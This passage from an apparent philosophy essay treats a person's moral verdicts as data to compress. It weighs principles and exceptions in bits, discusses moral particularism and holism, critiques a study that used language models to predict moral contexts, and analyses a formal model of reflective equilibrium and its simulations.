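| Bits to identify the errors with the clause | 12 (2 errors) | 138 (20 errors) |
| Bits saved | 18 | 185 |
| Cost of the clause | 50 | 50 |

The clause saves about 0.19 bits a case, so it becomes worth adding at about 270 cases if such lies keep turning up at the same rate. If the other 900 cases contained no such lies, and the 60 errors were mostly of other kinds, the clause would still correct only four verdicts and save 16 bits. Whether a case counts as an exception or deserves a principle therefore depends on how often similar cases recur. A hospital chaplain who hears about such lies every week has good reason to include the clause, but Irene may not.

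The single-case information score can locate the verdicts that a list predicts badly, but it can't tell us whether they belong to one kind. Correcting just one of Irene's six errors saves 4 bits, enough for a single word. The rule thus guards against clauses like the one about two drinks a day and four years of waiting, which spent fourteen words on one slip. (Irene might instead decide that her verdict was mistaken and change it, which is the subject of the next section.)

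The number of bits a clause takes also depends on the reader's vocabulary. If the reader knows what "informed consent" means, the writer can add "unless it undermines informed consent". At four bits a word, this clause takes 20 bits and is worth adding once there are about 110 cases, provided it picks out the same lies.

### A promise with four clauses

Principles about promises tend to accumulate exceptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy imagines someone defending the principle that a promise is always a reason to do what one promised. A critic points out that people sometimes promise to do immoral things, so the defender adds a condition. The critic then mentions promises made under duress, and the defender adds another.

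In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith give an example in which the verdict reverses twice. We hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that it saved a life, and judge it right. Finally we learn that it also led to many more deaths, and judge it wrong again.

Suppose Irene judges 1,000 cases of broken promises, and the principle "breaking a promise is wrong" mispredicts 60 of her judgments. The table adds one clause at a time to this principle, with invented error counts.

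| Clause added | Cost in bits | Errors left | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unless you promised something immoral" | 20 | 20 | 185 |
| "or you promised under duress" | 20 | 8 | 74 |
| "or keeping it would cost a life" | 28 | 2 | 45 |
| "except when breaking it would cost more lives" | 32 | 1 | 9 |

The clause about saving a life corrects seven verdicts but creates a new error, because it excuses someone who saved one person and let several others die. Correcting this error requires another clause, which takes 32 bits to write and saves 9. The only remaining error concerns another of Dancy's examples, a person who has promised not to keep their next three promises.

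Dancy writes that the exchange between critic and defender "has no obvious stopping point". But under the two-part code, the encoder should stop after three clauses, even though the principle still has exceptions, because these 1,000 cases don't justify a longer one. In a war, cases that trade some lives against others might be common enough to justify the fourth clause.

### The cases that short principles miss

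The principles in the shortest description leave out rare kinds of cases, however much they matter. Identifying one error among 1,000 cases takes 10 bits, so it is worth adding at most two words to the principles for a kind of case that comes up once. If Irene gives only one verdict about torture and her other principles mispredict it, the encoder will list it as an exception, even if she considers it the most important verdict of the thousand. An experimenter could weight errors on grave cases more heavily, but would then have to decide how much more.

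Short lists also tend to miss cases in which several considerations apply at once. Ten principles can be combined into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and most of these combinations will be rarer than the individual considerations. Whether they are worth including depends on the number of cases. For example, Agrawal and colleagues added weights to their short Moral Machine model, many of them for combinations of features. These weights saved about 580,000 bits over the whole dataset, or 3,000 for each added weight, which is easily enough to justify them, but they would save only half a bit in total over one visitor's thirteen choices.

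### Features that change sides

Dancy doubts that adding more clauses is the solution. He defends moral particularism, the view, against generalists, that sound moral judgment does not depend on a supply of principles.

Dancy's main argument is the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or may count against it. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but can count in its favour if the act is a protest against a law that intrudes on private life. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but Dancy denies that this is a reason to do it.

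Holism goes beyond the claim that one reason can outweigh another. W. D. Ross, whose 1930 list of duties is the standard generalist example, accepted that breaking a promise can be right but held that a promise always counts for something. Holism and Ross's view can imply different verdicts. Suppose Irene has promised a blackmailer, under threat, to meet him, and it is raining lightly. If duress cancels the promise altogether, the rain is reason enough to stay at home, but it may not be if the promise still counts for something.

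If the effect of every feature depends on all the others, a person's verdicts may have no short description. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 ways. If the verdicts on these combinations were split about evenly and followed no pattern, writing them down would take about a million bits.

However, holism alone does not imply this. Consider the rule "an act is wrong if it has an odd number of the twenty features". Adding any feature reverses the verdict, so each one counts for the act in half of all combinations of the others and against it in the other half. Knowing whether an act has any one feature does not help predict the verdict, yet the rule fits in one sentence. Holism is therefore a much better argument against giving each feature a fixed weight than against short principles in general.

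Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend generalism, point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) that reasons may vary with context in ways we can codify. They suggest that Kant held such a view: someone's happiness counts in favour of an act if the act is consistent with his supreme principle, the categorical imperative, and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Whether a principle is accidental matters if we want to know what makes acts wrong. But for predicting Irene's judgments, an accidental regularity is as useful as any other, as long as it continues to hold in new cases.

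Other versions of particularism have different consequences for compression. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, defends a weak form in which some considerations count for an act in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. This would leave principles a secure but limited role. In Richard Holton's version, each moral truth is explained by some principle, but no finite set of principles explains them all. If he is right, no finite list is free of errors. But lossy compression allows some errors, so a short list might still predict Irene's judgments in 95% of the cases she actually meets.

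Dancy also denies that we need principles to predict one another. A review of his 2004 book *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates this with Patty, a particularist who is predictable because she assesses the reasons in each case correctly. A decoder that is good at moral judgment could predict Patty without any code, by working out the right answer itself. That method would not predict Irene's judgment of a case when it differs from the decoder's.

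### Learning from finitely many cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that anyone who can use the words "right" and "wrong" must have grasped a pattern that connects them to the non-moral features of acts. People learn these words from a finite number of cases and go on to apply them to new ones. If the acts we call right had nothing in common apart from being right, the cases a learner had seen would give no guidance about the next.

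The argument is against the claim that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies share no natural feature. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends shapelessness against a related objection from the same three philosophers, that a word must apply to things because of how they are. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, accepts that particularists must explain how people acquire moral concepts, but rejects the inference that only a generalist can do so.

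In his encyclopedia entry, Dancy compares moral knowledge to knowing the word "and". The word usually joins two claims, but it does something else in "two and two make four", and something else again when a parent finds a child downstairs at midnight and says "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker knows a range of uses that share no core meaning, and can understand new ones. Likewise, someone who knows what cruelty is knows the kinds of difference it can make.

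The best answer to Jackson, Pettit and Smith is that a learnable pattern may have no short statement. Suppose a child learns the pattern from 10,000 cases that adults have marked "right" or "wrong". Anyone who has the case descriptions and generalises as the child does can recover the pattern from those marks, which take at most 10,000 bits. Learning from finitely many cases therefore guarantees a finite code, but this code consists of demonstrations, and the argument doesn't show that a few sentences could replace them.

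Dancy has suggested that neural networks might help explain how people learn right from wrong without rules. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini trains simple networks to classify moral cases and uses them to raise doubts about that suggestion. He asks whether people rely on "surveyable" standards, meaning ones limited in length and complexity, which is close to asking whether verdicts have a short code.

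A network's size is weak evidence either way, because a network may store a pattern in a form nobody can read even when a readable form exists. Agrawal and colleagues found this when their labelled weights matched the Moral Machine network.

How short a principle can be also depends on which words the encoder may use. Shapelessness concerns descriptions in non-moral terms, so even if cruel acts have no natural feature in common, "cruelty is wrong" is still a short principle for a reader who can recognise cruelty. Dancy has a separate objection to that principle. He thinks a cruel response is sometimes exactly what the situation calls for, so even cruelty can count in favour of an act, and considerateness against one.

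### Finitely many reasons

McKeever and Ridge's defence of principles starts from practical wisdom, the ability to judge reliably across a wide range of new situations. They accept holism for the sake of argument, but hold that nobody could have this ability unless a finite number of considerations can be reasons, and a finite number of conditions can switch those reasons on or off in regular ways. They argue that knowing what is right in one case requires only default principles, such as that pain is bad, other things being equal, while full practical wisdom presupposes principles without exceptions, which the wise person may grasp only implicitly.

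Their encyclopedia entry also reports objections to this argument. Mark Schroeder argues that we regularly gain knowledge in other fields without relying on principles, and that the argument assumes too much about how far practical wisdom extends. Others see practical wisdom as a skill that covers many situations but can fail in entirely new ones. Pekka Väyrynen holds that principles with built-in hedges are enough to explain practical wisdom.

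Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, a finite set of principles need not be short. Suppose there are twenty kinds of reason, and ten conditions can cancel each of them. If any one condition is enough, 200 clauses cover everything. At seven words a clause, that is 1,400 words, or about 5,600 bits. If cancellation depends on which combination of conditions holds, each reason has 1,024 combinations, and the list could need more than 20,000 entries. The argument from practical wisdom is no reason to expect the shorter list.

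Hedged principles are short because they leave the reader to fill in the exceptions. Holton reads "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, and that's it, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle overrides this one. Mark Lance and Margaret Little read it as a claim about normal conditions, which exclude a game where bluffing is part of the fun. Either version takes only a few words, but a decoder already needs information about what overrides the principle or which conditions are normal. It will probably excuse the bluff, but it won't have any information about an exception that only Irene makes.

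### Three hundred scenarios sorted by context

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tried to use people's judgments to learn when the same kind of act is acceptable and when it isn't. They wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect, stealing, illegal protest, lying to support someone and lying for one's own interest. Each of 101 participants judged 50 scenarios, answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", which gives about 17 judgments per scenario. They tried to predict the majority answer, so the study compresses the verdicts of a group rather than those of any one person.

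The method has three steps:

1. For each act, a program groups scenarios that received similar shares of blame, neutrality and support. A scenario that fits no existing group starts a new one, and groups that become alike are merged. The groups are the "moral contexts", and there were 32 of them across the six acts.
2. A language model reads the scenarios in each context and writes five features of two to five words that set it apart, such as "armed attacker". It may not use moral terms.
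3. A model learns how much weight to give each feature, uses the features to assign a scenario to a context, and predicts that context's most common answer.

The researchers tested the method by repeatedly holding out two of an act's 50 scenarios, but they describe this split only for learning the weights. The contexts and features seem to come from all 50 scenarios, including the judgments on the two held out, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

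Across three language models and three prompts, the predictions matched the majority in 55% to 63% of scenarios. Morlat and colleagues describe this as roughly double the 30% the same models scored when asked directly. In their detailed results, the direct answers average 44%, but that figure seems to include unusable replies counted as matches. With one prompt, Llama 8B failed to give a valid answer to 98% of the euthanasia scenarios and still scored 98%. Subtracting the unusable replies lowers the average to 30%. Much of the doubling therefore comes from models that did not answer in the required format.

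Qwen 80B, the largest of the three models, always gave a valid answer, which makes it the fairest comparison. These are averages over the prompts:

| Act | Asked directly | With contexts and features |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% |
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% |
| Lying to support someone | 59% | 35% |
| Lying for one's own interest | 44% | 31% |
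| Average | 45% | 59% |

The contexts improved predictions a great deal for three acts and made them worse for the other three. For lying, the predictions were about as accurate as random guessing among three answers. Morlat and colleagues don't report how accurate predictions would be if they always gave the most common answer for each act, so part of the 91% for killing to protect may be achievable without the contexts.

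The two-part code suggests that there were too few scenarios to justify so much description. At five features each, the contexts need about 150 features, or between 1,200 and 3,000 bits at four bits a word, before counting the weights. Writing down all 300 majority verdicts takes at most 475 bits. A standard clustering method produced 16 groups instead of 32, and in both cases about 90% of the majority verdicts matched their group's most common answer. The extra contexts do separate scenarios that 40% of people condemn from those that 80% condemn. Drawing that distinction would improve the score on log loss, but often not on matching the majority answer.

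The study provides almost no evidence for or against holism. It found that people support stealing in some circumstances and blame it in others, which both sides of the dispute expect. A generalist can say that the theft always counted against the act and that a starving child's need outweighed it. To test holism, an experimenter would have to check whether the same feature makes an act better in one context and worse in another.

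The lying scenarios bear more directly on whether verdicts have a short code. Their majority verdicts fitted the contexts well, at 92% for self-interested lies and 78% for supportive ones, as expected, because the program built the contexts from the judgments. The method failed at the harder task of recognising from a few phrases which context a lie belonged to. It also failed with features the researchers wrote when they designed the scenarios, scoring 20% and 32%. For illegal protest, by contrast, the researchers' own features raised the score to 94%.

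The results on lying are weak evidence for the particularist view that no short description separates the lies people excuse from the lies they condemn. 48 training scenarios are very few for learning the weights of some 25 features, and with 17 judges, a couple of people can change the majority answer. Better features or more scenarios might reveal a pattern, as better features did for protest.

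## Reflective equilibrium: changing the verdict instead of the principle

When Irene's principles mispredict one of her verdicts, an encoder can list the verdict as an exception or write a clause to cover it. Irene herself can instead change the verdict. Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting judgments and principles to each other until they agree. Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that Nelson Goodman first proposed it as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later named it and used it in ethics to support his theory of justice.

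*Reflective Equilibrium on the Fringe* (Dicher 2020) quotes Goodman's view that we must change a rule when it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to change. If Irene's principle about lies excuses the doctor who hides a diagnosis, she can amend the principle or come to accept what the doctor did, whichever she is more willing to do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls thought that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations up to first principles. The entry therefore distinguishes judgments from principles by their role rather than by generality. Judgments are the views a person actually holds, and principles are candidates for representing those views.

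### Three measures and a weighted sum

Critics have long complained that this description is too vague to apply or test. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) answer with a model that a computer can run. The model has a fixed pool of n sentences and their negations, and a fixed list of valid arguments connecting them. The person's commitments C are the sentences she currently accepts, and C₀ are the ones she started with. Her commitments may contradict each other indirectly, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. A theory T is a consistent set of principles from the same pool, and K is everything T implies, including the principles themselves.

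Account measures how well the theory fits the current commitments:

A(C, T) = 1 − (D/n)².

D is a sum of penalties. A sentence adds 1 if the person has a view on it and the theory either contradicts that view or implies no answer, and 0.3 if the theory implies an answer and she has no view.

Systematicity rewards a theory that derives many consequences from few principles:

S(T) = 1 − ((|T| − 1) / |K|)²,

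where |T| and |K| are the numbers of principles and of implied sentences. An empty theory scores zero.

Faithfulness measures how much of the starting point survives:

F(C | C₀) = 1 − (D₀/n)².

D₀ is the number of initial commitments that the person has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum,

Z = α_A A + α_S S + α_F F,

with weights that add up to one. Beisbart and colleagues use 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness in their examples. A global optimum is a pair of commitments and theory with the highest Z for a given starting point. If the theory also implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else, the pair is a full reflective equilibrium.

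### How the verdict on the doctor gives way

Suppose the pool has six sentences, two of which are principles:

- Broad: a lie is permissible if it spares someone pain.
- Narrow: a lie is permissible if it spares someone pain and no serious decision depends on the truth.

The other four are Irene's initial verdicts. She permits three white lies, including the one about the sweater, and condemns the doctor's lie. The broad principle permits all four lies. It implies the narrow principle, which permits the white lies but does not determine whether the doctor's lie is permissible.

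The table compares her three best options under two sets of weights, listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. In each case she also accepts whatever her principles imply, unless it contradicts a verdict she keeps.

| What Irene does | A | S | F | Z (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | Z (0.375, 0.4, 0.225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the doctor verdict to the narrow principle as a second principle | 1 | 0.972 | 1 | 0.9944 | 0.9889 |
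| Gives up the doctor verdict | 1 | 1 | 0.972 | 0.9917 | 0.9938 |
| Keeps the verdict with no principle behind it | 0.972 | 1 | 1 | 0.9861 | 0.9896 |

Each option lowers one measure by 1/36 and leaves the others perfect, so the best option is the one that lowers the measure with the lowest weight. With the first weights, that measure is systematicity, and Irene keeps her verdict as a principle of its own. The second set doubles the weight on systematicity and shrinks the other two in proportion. Faithfulness then has the lowest weight, so Irene gives up the verdict. The best option changes when the weight on systematicity rises above about 0.27. With the default weights, she also gives up the verdict.

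Irene gives up her verdict about the doctor under either principle, but the narrow one leaves her with no view, while the broad one leads her to approve of the lie. The model scores these outcomes equally because its faithfulness measure penalizes a dropped verdict as much as a reversed one, and its systematicity measure gives every single-principle theory a perfect score, however little the theory implies.

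Freivogel and Cacean (2024), who tested the model at length in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, treat that feature of systematicity as a shortcoming. They consider several replacements in their appendix *Alternative Systematicity Measures*. One counts only the implications that go beyond the principles themselves, (|K| − |T|)/(n − 1). On this measure, the broad principle scores 1, the narrow one 0.6, and the narrow one plus the doctor verdict 0.8. Irene would then approve of the doctor's lie under either set of weights in the table. So whether she loses a conviction or adopts its opposite can depend on how the modeller counts implications.

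The outcome can also depend on which sentences are in the pool. A single sentence joining the narrow principle to the doctor verdict would imply all four of Irene's initial verdicts. Systematicity would then be perfect, and she would have nothing to revise. This is the old problem of treating two claims joined by a semicolon as one principle. Beisbart and colleagues reply that a pool need not contain such conjunctions, and that the modeller can leave complicated principles out. That avoids the problem, but it requires someone to decide in advance which exceptions may count as part of a principle.

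### Adjusting one side at a time

Nobody reflects by comparing every possible combination of commitments and theory. The model therefore includes a process that alternates between the two:

1. Hold the commitments fixed and choose the theory that gives the highest Z.
2. Hold the theory fixed and choose the commitments that give the highest Z.
3. Repeat until neither step changes anything. If several choices tie and the current one is not among them, pick one at random.

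No step lowers Z and the number of combinations is finite, so the process always stops. It may still stop short of the global optimum.

With the default weights, Irene first chooses the narrow principle alone. She then drops the doctor verdict and accepts the narrow principle as a commitment, after which nothing changes. With the second set of weights in the table, she first chooses the narrow principle and the doctor verdict together, then accepts everything they imply and gets stuck there. Giving up the verdict would raise Z from 0.9889 to 0.9938, but only if she changed her theory and her commitments at the same time. Changing either one alone would lower Z.

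The order of steps also matters in one of Beisbart and colleagues' own examples, which has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the denial of 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the denial of 4. The person starts by accepting 3 to 7. The first theory consists of 2 and 3, with 3 included only to account for her commitment to 3. She then switches from accepting 4 to rejecting it, to match the theory. In the next round, the process removes 3 from the theory and then from her commitments.

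Sentence 3 stays in the theory in the first round because of the squares in the formulas. Leaving it out would have lowered account by 0.086, since the theory already clashed with her view of 4. Once she has reversed that view, leaving out 3 lowers account by only 0.020, and the gain in systematicity outweighs that loss. She has learned nothing new about 3, and the loss is smaller only because she changed her mind about 4.

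The process can also discard general convictions. In another example, the person accepts claims 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are inconsistent because 2 implies that 4 is false. She rejects 2, the most general of the four, and adopts 1 as her principle.

### Half a million simulated reflections

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points on the seven-sentence structure. It ended at a global optimum in 95% of the runs, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria. When they varied the weights at random in their four worked examples, 88% of the runs ended at a global optimum, and 65% of those optima were full equilibria.

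Freivogel and Cacean tested a much wider range of conditions, described in their *Introduction*. They generated 200 random sets of arguments on pools of six to nine sentences and their negations, with 20 random starting points for each pool size and 36 combinations of weights. They ran the original model and three variants, for 576,000 set-ups in all. Because the sentences had no content, the results describe the method rather than anyone's moral judgments.

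*Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that 76% of the original model's distinct endpoints were global optima, but that the process found only 49% of all global optima. An earlier version of *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* breaks down the 76% by weights. At the two settings nearest the defaults, the shares were 57% and 66%, well below the original 95%. In a variant that changes one sentence at a time, which is closer to how people reflect, only 33% of the distinct endpoints were global optima, and the share fell as the pool of sentences grew. This is a problem for realistic cases, because the full search soon becomes impossible as the pool grows. One reconstruction of a famous article on trolley cases needs 25 sentences, which allows about 850 billion sets of commitments at each step.

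The optima are strongly biased towards brevity. *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness* reports that in the original model 73% had a single principle, while only 11.5% had a perfect fit between theory and commitments and 11.5% kept every initial commitment. These figures are averages over all the weights, and the perfect score for any single principle probably contributes to the 73%. However, the bias rarely led to the absurd result of one principle and one commitment, which *Trivial Endpoints* reports for fewer than 1% of the optima.

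Two of the variants replace the squares with plain proportions, since Freivogel and Cacean found no reason for the squares in the original paper. Their proof in *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants* considers one sentence at a time. Revising a verdict that clashes with the theory gains α_A/n in account and loses at most α_F/n in faithfulness. If account has the higher weight, every clash at an optimum therefore ends in favour of the theory, and if faithfulness does, every initial verdict survives. A small shift in the weights can thus take a person from revising all the mismatches to revising none, whereas with the squares the change is gradual.

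The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues answer that how conservative it is depends on the weight given to faithfulness, and they leave open how the weights should be set. The method itself may require particular weights, or they may vary with the topic or be up to the person reflecting.

### The lossy code inside the model

In a full equilibrium the commitments are exactly what the theory implies, so account equals 1 and the score becomes

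Z = α_A + α_S S(T) + α_F [1 − (D₀/n)²].

D₀ now counts the initial verdicts that the theory contradicts or fails to cover. Maximising this expression trades the economy of the principles against their errors on those verdicts, and the ratio α_F/α_S sets the weight of an error relative to economy. Rate-distortion theory describes the same kind of tradeoff, and the principles in a full equilibrium are a lossy code for Irene's initial verdicts.

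An encoder leaves Irene's verdict on the doctor as it is and counts the mismatch as distortion. In the model, she gives up the verdict, so the mismatch no longer lowers account and shows up only as a loss of faithfulness. The broad principle would fit all four of her revised verdicts but only three of her original ones. A perfect fit after reflection therefore doesn't show that the principles compress her earlier judgments well. An experimenter could learn more by asking her about new cases some weeks later, without showing her the list. If she again condemns a doctor who lies, her revision changed what she wrote down but not how she judges.

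The two approaches also treat untested cases differently. A code scores better if it predicts verdicts that the encoder never saw. In the model, an implication that Irene has not yet considered counts against the theory until she accepts it, and there is no penalty for accepting it. She can therefore accept many new verdicts because her principle implies them, and faithfulness will remain perfect.

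The model also doesn't record how strongly she holds each view, so it penalizes dropping her verdict on torture the same as dropping her verdict on the sweater. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, but that they left them out to keep the number of adjustable quantities low.

### Simplicity as a reason to revise

The model shows what happens when a person values simple principles, but it doesn't show that she should let them overrule her verdicts. One argument that she should draws on how scientists treat measurement error. *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Cummins, 1998) describes reflective equilibrium as ordinary scientific practice under a new name, in which a theory accounts for a set of observations and scientists may dismiss an observation that still doesn't fit as noise. If Irene's verdicts are noisy,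 a principle that fits nearly all of them might be more trustworthy than the few it contradicts.

We can work out when that would be so. Suppose a verdict is mistaken with probability e, the principle gives the right answer with probability r, and the two err independently. When they conflict over a case with two possible verdicts, the probability that the verdict is the mistaken one is

e r / (e r + (1 − e)(1 − r)).

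Suppose 10% of Irene's verdicts are wrong. When a verdict conflicts with the principle, the probability that the principle is right is 68% if it is right 95% of the time overall, 50% if it is right 90% of the time, and 31% if it is right 80% of the time. Irene should side with the principle only if it is more reliable than her verdicts.

Simplicity helps establish that reliability, because there are far fewer short principles than long ones, so it is less likely that one of them fits by luck. At four bits a word, there are about 280 trillion twelve-word principles. If Irene had judged a hundred cases by tossing a coin, we would expect about 0.004 of these principles to match at least 90 of her verdicts. For 25-word principles, the expected number would be about 19 trillion. A good fit is therefore strong evidence of a real pattern in her verdicts if the principle is short, but almost no evidence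 if it is long.

The argument about slips depends on a real pattern, and an experimenter can test whether short principles pick out slips by asking the same questions again. If they do, the verdicts that the principles contradict should change more often than the others. Irene would then have a good reason to reconsider the contradicted verdicts first.

The argument is much weaker as a guide to moral truth. Suppose Omar grew up among people who thought that animals don't matter. He judges 19 of 20 acts of cruelty to animals permissible and condemns only the beating of an old dog he knew. The principle "Only harm to people is wrong" is short and fits 19 of the 20 verdicts. If he follows a method that favours simplicity, he will drop the twentieth. If animals do matter, he will have dropped the only verdict he got right. The calculation above fails here because the errors are not independent,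 since the principle came from verdicts that share the same mistake.

A scientist who suspects a shared error can try a different instrument, but Omar can only consult more of his own judgments or those of other people who may share his upbringing. Cummins adds that whether a dismissal is plausible depends partly on the currently accepted theory, so whether Omar may ignore the dog case depends partly on the principle it challenges.

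Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that Omar should reflect more widely. The model covers mainly narrow reflective equilibrium, whereas in the wide kind background theories also constrain the result. If Omar believes that dogs feel pain much as people do, and that pain matters whoever feels it, these beliefs support his verdict on the old dog and count against the simple principle. This is a good defense of reflective equilibrium, but it does not defend simplicity, because the verdict is supported by other beliefs that make Omar's overall view more complicated.

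Freivogel and Cacean point out that if the model gives no weight to faithfulness to the initial verdicts, the best-scoring positions are all the single-principle theories, each paired with whatever it implies. "Only harm to people is wrong" and "hurting an animal is as bad as hurting a person" would then both score a perfect 1. Since the two tie on simplicity and internal fit, only the initial verdicts give a reason to prefer one, which is why Beisbart and colleagues allow that those verdicts may have some credibility of their own. If they do, every revision made for the sake of simplicity discards some evidence.

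If simplicity did lead towards the truth, we might also hope that people with different starting points would end up close together. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model, of a whole community. Every member reached an equilibrium, but the community had surprising difficulty settling on a small number of them. Such disagreement makes reaching an equilibrium weak evidence of having found the moral truth, though it doesn't prove that there is none.

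Short principles have practical advantages whether or not they are true. A hospital might adopt the rule "never deceive a patient" because staff can remember it and patients can rely on it. A nurse could support that rule and still believe that one lie, told to a frightened patient, was right. She would support the rule because it is useful, and that gives her no reason to change her verdict on the lie.
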